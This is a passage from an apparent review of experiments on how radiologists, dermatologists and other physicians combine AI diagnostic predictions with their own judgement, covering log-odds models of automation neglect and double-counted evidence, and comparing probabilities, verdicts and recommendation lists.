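The benefit of history is the less robust of the two main results. It disappears in the last row and could be due to chance among the clear cases, though history may matter most in unclear cases. It also shrinks to 0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.3, when the researchers first correct each radiologist's probabilities for poor calibration. The panel also read the history, so if a note mentioning a cough made the specialists too ready to see pneumonia, participants who read the same note would agree with them more often without being more accurate.

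Agarwal and colleagues report that their alternative yes-or-no standards agree with the main one in at least 88.9% of cases. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the panel marked the two broad findings present only 14.7% of the time. A standard that marked everything absent would therefore agree with the panel in about 85% of cases.

None of these checks can show whether the AI detected disease that radiologists cannot see, because all six standards rely on radiologists' opinions of the same X-rays. Testing this would require better evidence, such as CT scans of every patient, regardless of what the X-ray seemed to show.

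### Past patients and an old classifier

The radiologists knew the cases were historical, so their mistakes could not hurt anyone. Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, explain that using historical cases avoided the ethical problems of high-stakes experiments. It might also have made the participants careless, so Agarwal and colleagues compared them with the Stanford radiologists who had read the same X-rays as part of the patients' care. Both groups disagreed with the panel in about 19% of cases, and offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

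These checks make it unlikely that the participants were simply less careful than usual. They do not show how radiologists would use AI with real patients, because the original Stanford readings did not involve this AI. For example, a doctor who fears being sued might be reluctant to dismiss an AI's warning. The patients also had no earlier X-rays for comparison, though radiologists often have them in practice.

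The checks also do not show how radiologists would use the AI after months of practice with it. Repeating the analysis with only the first condition each radiologist encountered guards against order effects but leaves few readings. The estimated effect of AI is then +1.1 points with a standard error of 1.8, which is compatible with either a useful benefit or a substantial harm.

The age of the classifier is a more serious limitation. CheXpert works from images of only 320 by 320 pixels, while the radiologists had high-resolution X-rays. Developers have since built larger systems, such as the one in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, whose first stage of fine-tuning used 384,208 images.

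A better classifier would probably help radiologists more, because it should make fewer errors and might give fewer of the middling probabilities that did harm here. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that assistance worked better where the AI's predictions were closer to the reference standard. But the cases that CheXpert got right may have differed from the rest in other ways. Every radiologist in the experiment used the same AI, so no robustness check can settle whether a better one would help more. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open whether their findings apply to generative AI, which can give reasons and answer questions as well as provide probabilities.

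## How do experts misjudge what an AI prediction adds?

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment moved their estimates towards the predictions of a more accurate AI but did not become more accurate. To work out which mistakes they made, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how a doctor's probability estimate changes when the doctor sees an AI prediction.

### The log-odds model

A doctor who combines evidence correctly multiplies the odds of disease by the likelihood ratio of each new finding. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, and the model then puts a weight on each part:

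final log-odds = *b* × AI's evidence + *d* × doctor's own log-odds

The doctor's own log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of disease the doctor would give without the AI. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of its prediction's likelihood ratio. The final log-odds are the doctor's answer after seeing the prediction. The weight *b* measures how much the AI's evidence counts in that answer, and *d* measures how much the doctor's own view counts.

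In terms of odds, the weights are exponents. With *b* = 0.5, a likelihood ratio of 4 counts as only 2, and with *b* = 0 it counts as 1, so the doctor ignores the AI. With *d* = 0.5, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3, so a doctor's estimate of 10% rises to 25%. The economist David Grether introduced this form in 1980 to describe how people depart from Bayes' rule, the correct rule for updating probabilities.

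When *b* = *d* = 1, the doctor gives full weight to both parts, and the answer is correct if the likelihood ratio accounts for what the doctor has already seen. Using a ratio that ignores this is called signal dependence neglect. Automation neglect means *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias means *b* is larger.

### Which mistakes can do harm

Suppose a disease has a base rate of 10%, a doctor puts a patient's probability of having it at 5%, and an AI puts it at 30%. The AI's prediction corresponds to odds of 3 to 7, compared with 1 to 9 for the base rate, so its likelihood ratio is about 3.9. If the AI's evidence is independent of the doctor's, the correct combined probability is 17%. A doctor with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 1 treats the ratio as only 1.4 and arrives at 7%.

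If doctors treat patients whose probability is above 10%, this doctor should treat the patient but doesn't. The AI's information is wasted, but the decision is no worse than it would be without the AI. More generally, when *d* = 1 and automation neglect is the only mistake, the AI can't make the doctor's decisions worse on average. The doctor adjusts the probability in the right direction but too little, so whenever the AI changes the decision, a perfect reasoner would have made the same change. Some patients will still fare worse, because even properly weighed evidence sometimes misleads.

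Automation bias has no such safeguard. A prediction with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 should raise the doctor's estimate of the probability of disease from 5% to about 7%. A doctor with *b* = 2 squares the ratio, reaches 11% and treats a patient who should not have been treated.

A value of *d* other than 1 can also do harm. With *d* = 0.88, a doctor who would have said 8% instead says just over 10%, even if the AI's prediction carries no information. Agarwal and colleagues prove these results for any threshold, except that a *d* other than 1 need not do harm when the threshold is exactly 50%.

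### Moving the wrong way

Signal dependence neglect can make a doctor revise an estimate in the wrong direction. The ratio of 3.9 describes patients in general, but this doctor has already looked at the X-ray. Perhaps the doctor noticed a shadow and judged it harmless, and the same shadow led to the AI's 30%. The doctor then needs to know how often the AI gives such a figure to patients with a similar shadow.

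In a hypothetical group of 1,000 of these patients, 50 have the disease. The AI gives about 30% to 20 of those 50 (40%), because it usually gives a higher figure when the disease is present. It also gives about 30% to 475 of the 950 patients without the disease (50%). The likelihood ratio is therefore 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8, and the probability of disease for a patient given this prediction is 20 in 495, or about 4%. The AI's 30% slightly lowers this patient's probability of disease, from 5% to about 4%, even though it sounds like a warning.

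| How the doctor uses the AI's 30% | Ratio applied | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 | 5% |
| Treats it as independent, with full weight | 3.9 | 17% |
| Treats it as independent, with *b* = 0.26 | 1.4 | 7% |
| Allows for the shadow, with full weight | 0.8 | 4% |

The doctor in the third row makes both mistakes and moves from 5% to 7% when the right answer is 4%. The mistakes partly offset each other, because a doctor who counted the same evidence twice but gave the AI full weight would have ended up at 17%. Persuading doctors to trust an AI more could therefore make some diagnoses worse if the doctors still double-counted evidence.

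### The estimates

Fitting the model requires the same radiologist to read the same patient with and without AI, which 68 of the 227 radiologists did. To estimate what the AI's prediction added, Agarwal and colleagues trained a program to predict the expert panel's verdict from the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's predictions. They then compared three versions of the model.

| What the version assumes about radiologists | *b* | *d* | J-statistic |
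|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore the overlap between their evidence and the AI's | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| They allow for overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| They also allow for evidence about the patient's other findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The J-statistic measures how poorly a version fits the data. If a version is right, the part of a radiologist's final answer that it doesn't explain should be unrelated to the AI's prediction and to other radiologists' readings of the same patient. A high J-statistic means a relationship remains. The first version fits much better than the others, and a gap this large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). In that version the radiologists make both mistakes, since they ignore the overlap and *b* is well below *d*.

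The same version fitted best across all findings with an AI prediction and for the overall judgement of whether a patient was normal. The researchers had not pre-registered these tests, so they chose the models after planning the experiment. Only the second version represents radiologists who allow for part of the overlap, and the researchers did not test other ways of partly allowing for it.

A further check grouped readings by how signal dependence neglect would affect them. Changes in error are in percentage points, and negative numbers mean less error.

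| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Change implied by the model with signal dependence neglect | Change implied by automation neglect alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −9.5 | −1.8 | −14.3 |
| Right direction, too far | 52% | +3.2 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 | +2.3 | −6.0 |

When each row is weighted by its share, the observed changes average about +0.2 points, close to the experiment's average effect of zero. Only the model with signal dependence neglect reproduces the harm in the last row, but it predicts a much smaller benefit than was observed in the first. The sorting depends partly on the unaided reading, which is also the baseline for the change, so the reversion to the mean that Yu and colleagues warned about could explain some of the pattern.

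Agarwal and colleagues found that when the AI gave a very low probability, radiologists lowered theirs on average and became more accurate. This rules out a simpler explanation they also considered, that radiologists might revise their probabilities upwards but never downwards, for example by reporting whichever is higher, the AI's probability or their own. Radiologists might do this because they fear liability for ruling out a disease.

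### What the estimates assume

The unaided reading has to serve as a proxy for what the radiologist knew when the AI's prediction was on the screen. A radiologist's readings of the same image vary from one time to the next, so Agarwal and colleagues filtered out this noise using other radiologists' readings of the same patient, which reflect the same X-ray but not the first radiologist's momentary lapses.

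It is harder to justify the assumption that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything their evidence shares with the AI's. Two radiologists may both report 5%, one after dismissing a shadow and the other after seeing nothing. An AI prediction of 30% means something different in each case, but the reported figure doesn't distinguish them. Including the radiologists' probabilities for other findings helps, since the one who saw a shadow may have given a higher figure for something else, but some overlap may remain.

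The estimate of automation neglect also depends on how well calibrated radiologists are. The model treats a radiologist's unaided probability as a correct summary of their own evidence. But radiologists' probabilities averaged 23%, while the panel marked the findings present in only 14.7% of cases.

When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the radiologists' probabilities for poor calibration before fitting the model, *b* rose to 0.60 and *d* fell to 0.64. The version with signal dependence neglect still fitted far better than the others. But the two weights were almost equal, so there is little sign that radiologists discounted the AI relative to their own judgement. The evidence for signal dependence neglect is therefore more robust than the evidence for automation neglect.

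The AI's poor calibration may also account for some of what looks like signal dependence neglect. In the largest of the three designs, its predictions averaged about 31%, roughly twice the rate at which the panel found the two conditions. A prediction of 30% was therefore about average for the AI. Radiologists who took it literally would have raised their estimates when they should not have, even if they understood the overlap. None of the three versions isolates this mistake.

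Finally, the model may have the wrong form. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 US residents to judge from photographs whether people were over 21. For each of 160 photographs, participants gave a probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer.

Participants who were nearly certain changed their estimates much more than the log-odds model implies they should. When they had given a probability of 10% or less and the AI's verdict was "over 21", their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 32%. Treating the verdict as independent evidence and giving it full weight would have raised it only to about 7%. Participants who started between 40% and 50% moved up by about 8 points, when full weight would have moved them by more than 20. Participants gave the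 same AI too much weight when they were nearly certain and too little when they were unsure, so a single value of *b* cannot describe how they used it.

A simpler rule described these participants better: people keep their original answer if the AI agrees and move part of the way towards 50% if it disagrees. This rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in their answers, compared with 42% for the log-odds model, although the log-odds model still best described about a third of individuals.

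The rule may not carry over to radiologists, who are experts and received probabilities instead of verdicts. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a more flexible formula and found that it implied nearly the same decisions. But they had treated every probability below 5% as 5% and every one above 95% as 95%, which hides how radiologists behave near certainty, where the log-odds model failed in the photograph experiment.

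### Overlap and the strength of the AI

The harm from signal dependence neglect depends on how much of the AI's evidence the doctor already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of AI advice into the value the prediction would have for a perfect reasoner with the doctor's knowledge and the loss from misusing it. The advice does harm when the loss is larger than the value.

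An AI can be worth more alongside a doctor than alone. In one example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of patients with it and 1% of patients without it. A single flag raises the probability of disease only to 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment, but two independent flags raise it to 83%.

Amin and colleagues model the evidence about a patient as a large pool of small, equally informative cues. The doctor has some of them and the AI has some. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the doctor already has. The task is to estimate a quantity, such as tumour size, and error is the average squared distance from the true value. In this model, the doctor gives the AI full weight but treats all its cues as new, and so counts the shared ones twice.

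Three numbers describe how informative each source is: τ₀ for what everybody knows beforehand, τ_H for the doctor's evidence and τ_A for the AI's. Each is a precision, meaning one divided by the variance of the errors. If T is the sum of the three, the doctor's average squared error with the AI is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is the error without overlap, and the second is the error that overlap adds. When λ is below one half, any AI helps this doctor, because it brings more new cues than ones the doctor already has. When λ is above one half, the AI helps only if τ_A is greater than (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), and a weaker AI increases the error.

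The table applies these formulas to a doctor who already has two-thirds of the AI's cues, with τ₀ and τ_H both equal to 1. Lower numbers are better.

| Precision of the AI's evidence (τ_A) | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI, ignoring overlap | Doctor with AI, combining perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

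The weak AI makes the doctor slightly worse. When the AI matches the doctor, the two together do better than either alone. The strongest AI does better alone than with the doctor. If the doctor already had more than three-quarters of the AI's cues, the best choice would switch directly from the doctor alone to the AI alone as the AI improved, with no stage where combining them was best.

Amin and colleagues expect λ to stay roughly constant as an AI improves, because the AI gathers new cues from the same sources in the same proportions. A new kind of input could change λ. For instance, giving an AI the patient's history would probably make it more accurate, but would also increase its overlap with a doctor who has read the same notes.

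They conclude that the AI alone will eventually outperform people who use it, unless those people learn to use it better. This depends on the AI having enough evidence, and in their model it can gather cues only from the sources it can access. An AI without a patient's history might therefore run out of new evidence before it overtook the doctor who uses it.

The framework is theoretical, and measuring λ in medicine remains a task for future work. It also omits automation neglect. A doctor who discounted the AI's prediction would count the shared cues less than twice, which should reduce the harm from a weak AI but lose more of the benefit of a strong one.

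### Distrust or overconfidence?

People may discount an AI, which gives a low *b*, because they underestimate its accuracy or because they overestimate their own. *b* alone isn't enough to tell which. Evidence of the AI's accuracy might correct the first mistake, but people would need feedback on their own errors to correct the second.

General distrust does not explain the radiologists' behaviour well, since few of them thought the AI was inaccurate and only 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. In the experiment with photographs, Kovach and colleagues tested the effect of information by telling half of the participants that the AI was about 76% accurate and showing them in every round how often it was right for people over and under 21. These participants revised their answers in much the same way as the rest. They rated the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% among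 the participants who were not given this information.

Participants who rated the AI as more accurate gave it more weight, and those with more confidence in themselves gave it less, but both associations were small. When participants disagreed with the AI, they moved on average about 34% of the way towards its verdict. Each extra 10 points of believed accuracy went with 3.4 more points of movement, and each 10-point drop in self-confidence went with 2.8 more. Even if believed accuracy caused the movement, correcting it from 67% to the true 76% would raise the average movement only to about 37%. Neither belief, at least as measured by survey, accounts for much of the underweighting.

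People are also slow to learn how accurate an AI is. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants saw an AI succeed and fail at tasks such as correcting grammar and planning travel. They changed their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule implied.

The most direct evidence on how well radiologists assess themselves comes from Martin (2026), *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, which reanalysed the data on all 227 participants. Martin compared each radiologist's average confidence in their unaided yes-or-no answers with the share of those answers that were right. To avoid regression to the mean, he made this comparison on different patients from those used to measure the AI's benefit.

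Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. A match one standard deviation better was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points, about as large as the average gain of 0.52 points on this measure. The size of the mismatch predicted the gain, whether the radiologist was too confident or not confident enough. Overconfidence alone was associated with smaller gains, but this could have been due to chance (p = 0.12).

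Martin's main result is also fairly fragile, since it narrowly loses statistical significance when every radiologist is weighted equally (p = 0.054). It does not show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use AI. A fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky gives stronger evidence of overconfidence, though not among doctors.

A doctor who knew exactly how accurate they and the AI were could still show signal dependence neglect, by counting the same shadow once in their own judgement and again in the AI's prediction. Neither distrust nor overconfidence therefore explains the error. Accuracy figures describe how the AI performs across all patients, and the radiologists in the experiment had no figures specific to patients about whom they had already reached a similar view.

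## Should the AI give a probability, a verdict or a list of options?

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment were shown the AI's predictions as probabilities, and the intermediate probabilities made their diagnoses less accurate. The same program could have given them a verdict, such as "abnormal", or a short list of findings to consider.

A verdict is a probability with a threshold applied, so it contains less information. Suppose an AI calls patients positive when their probability of disease is above 30%. Of 100 positive patients, 60 have a probability of 40% and the other 40 have 90%, so about 60 of the 100 have the disease (24 + 36). A doctor who knows only the verdict has to assume a 60% risk for everyone. If treatment is worthwhile above 50%, this doctor treats all 100, while a doctor who sees the probabilities treats only the 40 at high risk.

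A doctor who reasoned perfectly would do at least as well with the AI's probability as with its verdict, because they could apply the same threshold to the probability themselves. Real doctors might do worse with the probability if they misjudge a figure such as 40% more badly than a plain "positive". A verdict also takes the choice of threshold away from the doctor.

Researchers have not settled on one form of AI output. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* sorted 34 studies by type of output. In 15 of them, the AI marked suspicious regions and gave probabilities for them, and in 11 it gave only a probability of cancer. Pooled results for "AI assistance" therefore average over quite different displays.

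### Matching the answer to the decision

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) is an early comparison of forms of support. In it, 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or training to be, diagnosed images of pigmented skin lesions. Each lesion belonged to one of seven categories, three malignant and four benign. Participants first gave a diagnosis unaided, which took 5.6 seconds on average, and then saw one form of support. The three AI forms below all came from the same image classifier.

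| Form of support | What participants saw | Effect on accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | A probability for each of the seven categories | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| Malignancy score | One probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images | Past images with known diagnoses | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |

The malignancy score didn't fit the task because a score of, say, 84% suggests cancer but doesn't show which of the three malignant categories is correct. Tschandl and colleagues think such a score might suit a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. The similar images contained relevant information, but participants had to work out the diagnosis from the resemblances, and they opened fewer images as the test went on.

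A second look at each lesion can't explain the 13-point gain from the class probabilities, because participants also had a second look with the malignancy score and the similar images, and their accuracy didn't improve.

Participants who saw the classifier's probabilities matched its accuracy but did not exceed it, so the gain was augmentation, not complementarity. The classifier's accuracy averaged 77.7% across the seven categories, which were equally represented in each test.

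The doctors paid attention to the AI's probabilities. They were more likely to switch to the AI's leading diagnosis when its probability was far above that of their own. When they kept a diagnosis that was not the AI's first choice, the AI had usually ranked it second or third. A verdict alone would not have shown them these probabilities or rankings.

The same responsiveness made people vulnerable to wrong predictions. In a follow-up with 155 participants, Tschandl and colleagues rearranged some of the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest one. The median effect of the AI changed from a gain of 9.5% to a loss of 6.3%, and experts did worse too.

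### One recommendation or several options?

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested and found no support for the idea that doctors might accept a single recommendation without much thought, but would have to choose if they saw several options or a warning about what to avoid.

The experiment ran from October to December 2025 and concerned treatment rather than diagnosis. In sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, doctors must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI found the 100 past patients most similar to the current one and calculated the in-hospital death rate among them for each of twelve treatment plans. It then recommended the plan with the lowest rate.

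In the records of 6,928 patients, following the AI's recommendations was associated with better outcomes than the clinicians' actual decisions. The advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. Sivaraman and colleagues chose six complex cases for the experiment, so they tested the AI where it was weak.

Each of 228 US critical care physicians managed four to six written cases, choosing from 14 to 16 plans per case. Each physician saw one type of advice on all cases except one, selected at random, which had no advice for comparison. Five specialists who had not seen the AI's output scored every plan from 1 to 7, and the highest-scoring plan or plans for each patient counted as optimal.

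| Type of advice | Optimal choices by physicians | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | – |

No type of advice significantly changed the odds of an optimal choice compared with no advice. The single recommendation came closest, with odds 1.69 times those of unaided physicians, but after adjustment for the number of comparisons this could have been due to chance (p = 0.077). The only significant difference was between the single recommendation and the options to avoid (p = 0.002). The evidence for that difference was weaker in Sivaraman and colleagues' preplanned analysis, which used the full seven-point scores (p = 0.049).

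The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% is still large. A single recommendation is either optimal for a patient or not, so 31.8% means that the AI was right in about two of the six cases. Physicians who saw this poor advice did far better than the AI, and apparently no worse than physicians who didn't see it.

Sivaraman and colleagues explain this by "advice adaptation", in which a physician adjusts a recommendation into a better plan instead of accepting or ignoring it. They arranged the plans on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and called a plan "adjacent" if it was one step from the AI's. For example, a physician might accept the recommended amount of fluid but add a vasopressor. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% of physicians chose an adjacent plan, compared with 25.5% without AI, although this increase could have been chance. When it was good, the share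 fell from 48.7% without AI to 21.3% with it. In the cases with poor advice, adjacent plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

For one patient, a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure, the recommendation made physicians 24 percentage points more likely to choose a conditional plan. They would start a vasopressor only if fluid failed. The AI could not have proposed that plan, because none of its twelve plans was conditional.

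Sivaraman and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that physicians adapted to the quality of the advice. But physicians who always moved one step towards the AI's plan, without judging its quality, might produce a similar result. When the advice was good, nearly half of the unaided physicians were already one step from the AI's plan, so moving one step would make them match it. When the advice was poor, most started further away, so one step would only bring them next to it. Physicians also became more likely to choose the AI's exact plan, from 8.0% to 26.8% overall, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

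If physicians were only compromising between their own plans and the AI's, they did well because the best plans happened to be close to the AI's bad ones. Six cases are too few to show how often that happens. The researchers also added this analysis after collecting the data.

The physicians' comments offer some support for the idea that a single recommendation made them think. Seven wrote that the AI had prompted them to think harder about the patient or reassess the case, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. Some who saw several options were frustrated that the options pointed in opposite directions. Twenty-three of the physicians who saw options to avoid said they would rather know what to do.

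### Lists of possible diagnoses

In diagnosis, the equivalent of a list of treatment options is a list of candidate diseases. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians had access to such a list. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits, taking the top-ranked one in 60.9% and a lower-ranked one in about 23%. This suggests that the lower-ranked diagnoses matter, but the clinicians could see the list, so their agreement with it doesn't show that it was accurate or that it helped them.

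The family physicians in the trial by Cusacovich and colleagues became more accurate with a list, but the comparison group had no AI, so the trial doesn't show whether a list works better than a single answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* does compare a standard answer with a list of diagnoses, but as part of a test of explanations.

Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how many diagnoses to list. In a simple version, developers run the program on past patients whose diagnoses they know and look at the probability it gave each patient's correct diagnosis. They then find a cut-off that this probability reached in, say, 90% of those patients. For a new patient, the program lists every diagnosis whose probability reaches the cut-off, which might be one in a clear case and four in a difficult one. If the new patients resemble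 the old ones, about 90% of the lists will include the correct diagnosis.

This guarantee is an average over all patients. Lists could include the correct diagnosis for 95% of patients with common diseases but only 50% of patients with rare ones, and still meet the target if rare diseases made up about a tenth of cases.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that these lists may show more clearly than a single answer that several diagnoses fit the evidence, but that there is no clear account of how they affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* tested three versions of the method on images of cervical cells and compared the lists with the categories that several experts had chosen. The lists reliably contained the correct category but often also included unlikely ones. A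 doctor might spend time ruling these out, or learn to ignore the list.

The benefit to doctors remains a hypothesis. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025), for example, leaves to future work a randomised comparison of radiologists with and without its system.

### Organising the facts or recommending an action

An AI could also organise the facts without giving an answer. This might help in an emergency, when doctors have to absorb spoken information quickly and remember it. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested both approaches in the care of badly injured children.

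Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and other trained providers from six US healthcare organisations worked through twelve simulated cases, based on real patients with a borderline need for treatment. They decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed neurosurgery. A voice reported the findings one by one, as in a trauma room, and participants then had 30 seconds to complete their answers.

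In three cases the participants had no support. In another three, a screen collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the screen also displayed risk levels and recommendations at the end. No real AI was involved. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made a quarter of them wrong.

| Comparison | Ratio of the odds of a correct decision (95% confidence interval) |
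|---|---|
| Organised information compared with no support | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Information and recommendations compared with no support | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |
| Information and recommendations compared with information alone | 1.44 (0.96 to 2.14) |

Only the second difference was statistically significant. This does not show that recommendations work better than organised information, because the direct comparison in the third row was inconclusive. Neither kind of support made participants slower.

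Other results cast doubt on whether the recommendations themselves produced the gain. In about a third of the decisions where a recommendation was due, participants finished the case before the recommendation appeared. Their accuracy also did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect recommendations, although following incorrect ones should have lowered it.

Participants were also more accurate in the recommendation cases before they had seen any recommendation. When they chose their final answer while the voice was still speaking, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% in the cases with information alone, even though the screens were the same up to that point. Part of this gap could arise because the 64% figure leaves out early mistakes that people later corrected. But participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one after a correct recommendation only 15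 times, which seems too few to explain the whole gap. Chance or differences between the cases probably explain some of the recommendations' apparent benefit.

With recommendations, participants were right 64% to 68% of the time, depending on when they answered, while the recommendations were right 75% of the time, so this is again augmentation at best. Eighteen participants told Mastrianni and colleagues that they had taken the recommendations into account, and twelve said they had ignored them. Some worried that overruling the AI could have legal consequences or make their team distrust them.

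### Showing how confident the AI is

A verdict can come with a confidence level, which restores some of the information that the threshold removed. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), participants worked on breast cancer cases with an AI that was about 80% accurate. When it displayed low confidence, they trusted it less, agreed with it less often and took longer over the diagnosis. Doctors should respond this way if the AI is wrong more often when its confidence is low.

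High confidence did not significantly change trust or agreement, but it was associated with slightly worse performance. The study suggests that participants may have relied on the AI too much, but they should then have agreed with it more often, and there was no clear sign of that.

Showing uncertainty can also increase trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn around diseased tissue on spinal scans. When they could also see the AI's uncertainty, they rated their trust in the outlines 3.8 out of 5, up from 3.2, and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. But trust and speed are useful only if physicians still notice incorrect outlines, and these measures don't show whether they did.

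The usefulness of a confidence level depends largely on whether it is reliable. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that the AI was 99.3% confident in the wrong diagnosis for one X-ray examination and 83.6% confident in the right diagnosis for another. A participant who relied on these figures would have trusted the wrong answer more. When the AI was right, participants improved after seeing its verdict and confidence level. But they had already seen a map of the regions that influenced the AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the verdict from that of the map.

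### The same verdict from an AI and from a familiar test

A plain verdict spares doctors from interpreting middling probabilities, which is partly why Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) used one in *AI adoption by human experts*. They found that doctors still misjudged the verdict when it came from an AI, though they used an equally accurate verdict from a familiar test almost perfectly.

The participants were 372 Danish primary care physicians, from about a fifth of the country's clinics. In late 2025 they assessed six written cases of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. For each patient, they estimated the probability of infection and said whether they would prescribe antibiotics, then did both again after seeing a positive or negative result. For about half of the physicians, the result came from a urine dipstick, a strip that changes colour when white blood cells are present.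 For the others, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical history and the dipstick result.

Huang and colleagues told both groups that the result had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. A positive result therefore doubles the odds of infection, and a negative result cuts them to a third, which makes the negative result the stronger evidence.

Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 points after a dipstick result and 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI result. Much of the difference came from physicians who barely used the AI. About 34% of the AI group changed their estimates by less than three points in most of their cases, compared with 7% of the dipstick group.

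Huang and colleagues also estimated how much weight physicians gave to each result, using the log-odds model that Agarwal and colleagues applied to radiologists. The table shows what their estimates imply for a physician whose initial estimate is 50%.

| Result | Correct new probability | Typical response to the dipstick | Typical response to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
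| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Physicians shifted their estimates by about 15 points after an AI result, whether it was positive or negative, as if both were equally informative. Those who used the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as to a positive dipstick, but still gave its negative results too little weight. Huang and colleagues think the difference comes from training. Medical students learn that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out an infection, but they have no such rule for a new AI tool, and the sensitivity and specificity figures alone were not enough to give them one.

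The error affected treatment. Physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. Some patients would take antibiotics they probably didn't need.

Physicians probably did not discount the AI to avoid counting the same evidence twice, though that would have been a good reason to do so. The AI's evidence included the patient's history, some of which they had already read in the case description. In the second part of the experiment, physicians saw a dipstick result and an AI result together, always pointing the same way. Half learned that the AI had already used the dipstick result, and a reminder appeared on every decision screen. The other half learned that it had not. Correct reasoning would have led the first group to move 7.3 points less than the second, but the two groups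 moved by almost the same amount, and the confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than 3.0 points.

This is signal dependence neglect. The evidence for it is more direct here than in the radiology experiment, because the researchers randomly varied what physicians knew about the overlap, whereas Agarwal and colleagues had to infer the overlap from a statistical model. The mistake also occurred with simple verdicts, so replacing probabilities with verdicts doesn't prevent it. Huang and colleagues suggest that an AI could instead combine several test results into one answer without showing them separately, or report only information the doctor doesn't already have. The first design would prevent some double counting, but the doctor could no longer check the individual results.

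The experiment is a limited test of the AI label because the tool was also new, and physicians might have been just as wary of an unfamiliar laboratory test. The patients were fictional and had no true diagnosis, so the study measures how far physicians departed from correct reasoning, not how many infections they missed. When asked what had influenced them, physicians who ignored the tool tended to mention distrust or its lack of transparency. None mentioned legal liability, perhaps because doctors in Denmark are rarely sued.

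### How firm are these differences?

No difference between forms of AI output is well established, because each ranking comes from a single experiment. The advantage of class probabilities in dermatology has the strongest support, since it was large and the same classifier produced all the forms. It probably reflects a general rule that the AI's answer should match the decision the doctor has to make. If so, a single malignancy score should do better when the doctor only has to decide whether a lesion is malignant, but none of these experiments tested that.

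The evidence for direct recommendations is weaker. Direct recommendations gave the best results in both the sepsis and the trauma experiments, which counts against the idea that vaguer advice protects doctors from an AI's mistakes. But they did not significantly outperform the next best form of advice in either experiment.

The choice between a probability and a verdict remains open, because none of these experiments gave doctors the same predictions in both forms and compared how accurately they diagnosed. For now, the case for verdicts rests mainly on the harm that middling probabilities did to radiologists' performance, but the Danish results show that doctors can misread verdicts too.

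## Do explanations help doctors tell good advice from bad?

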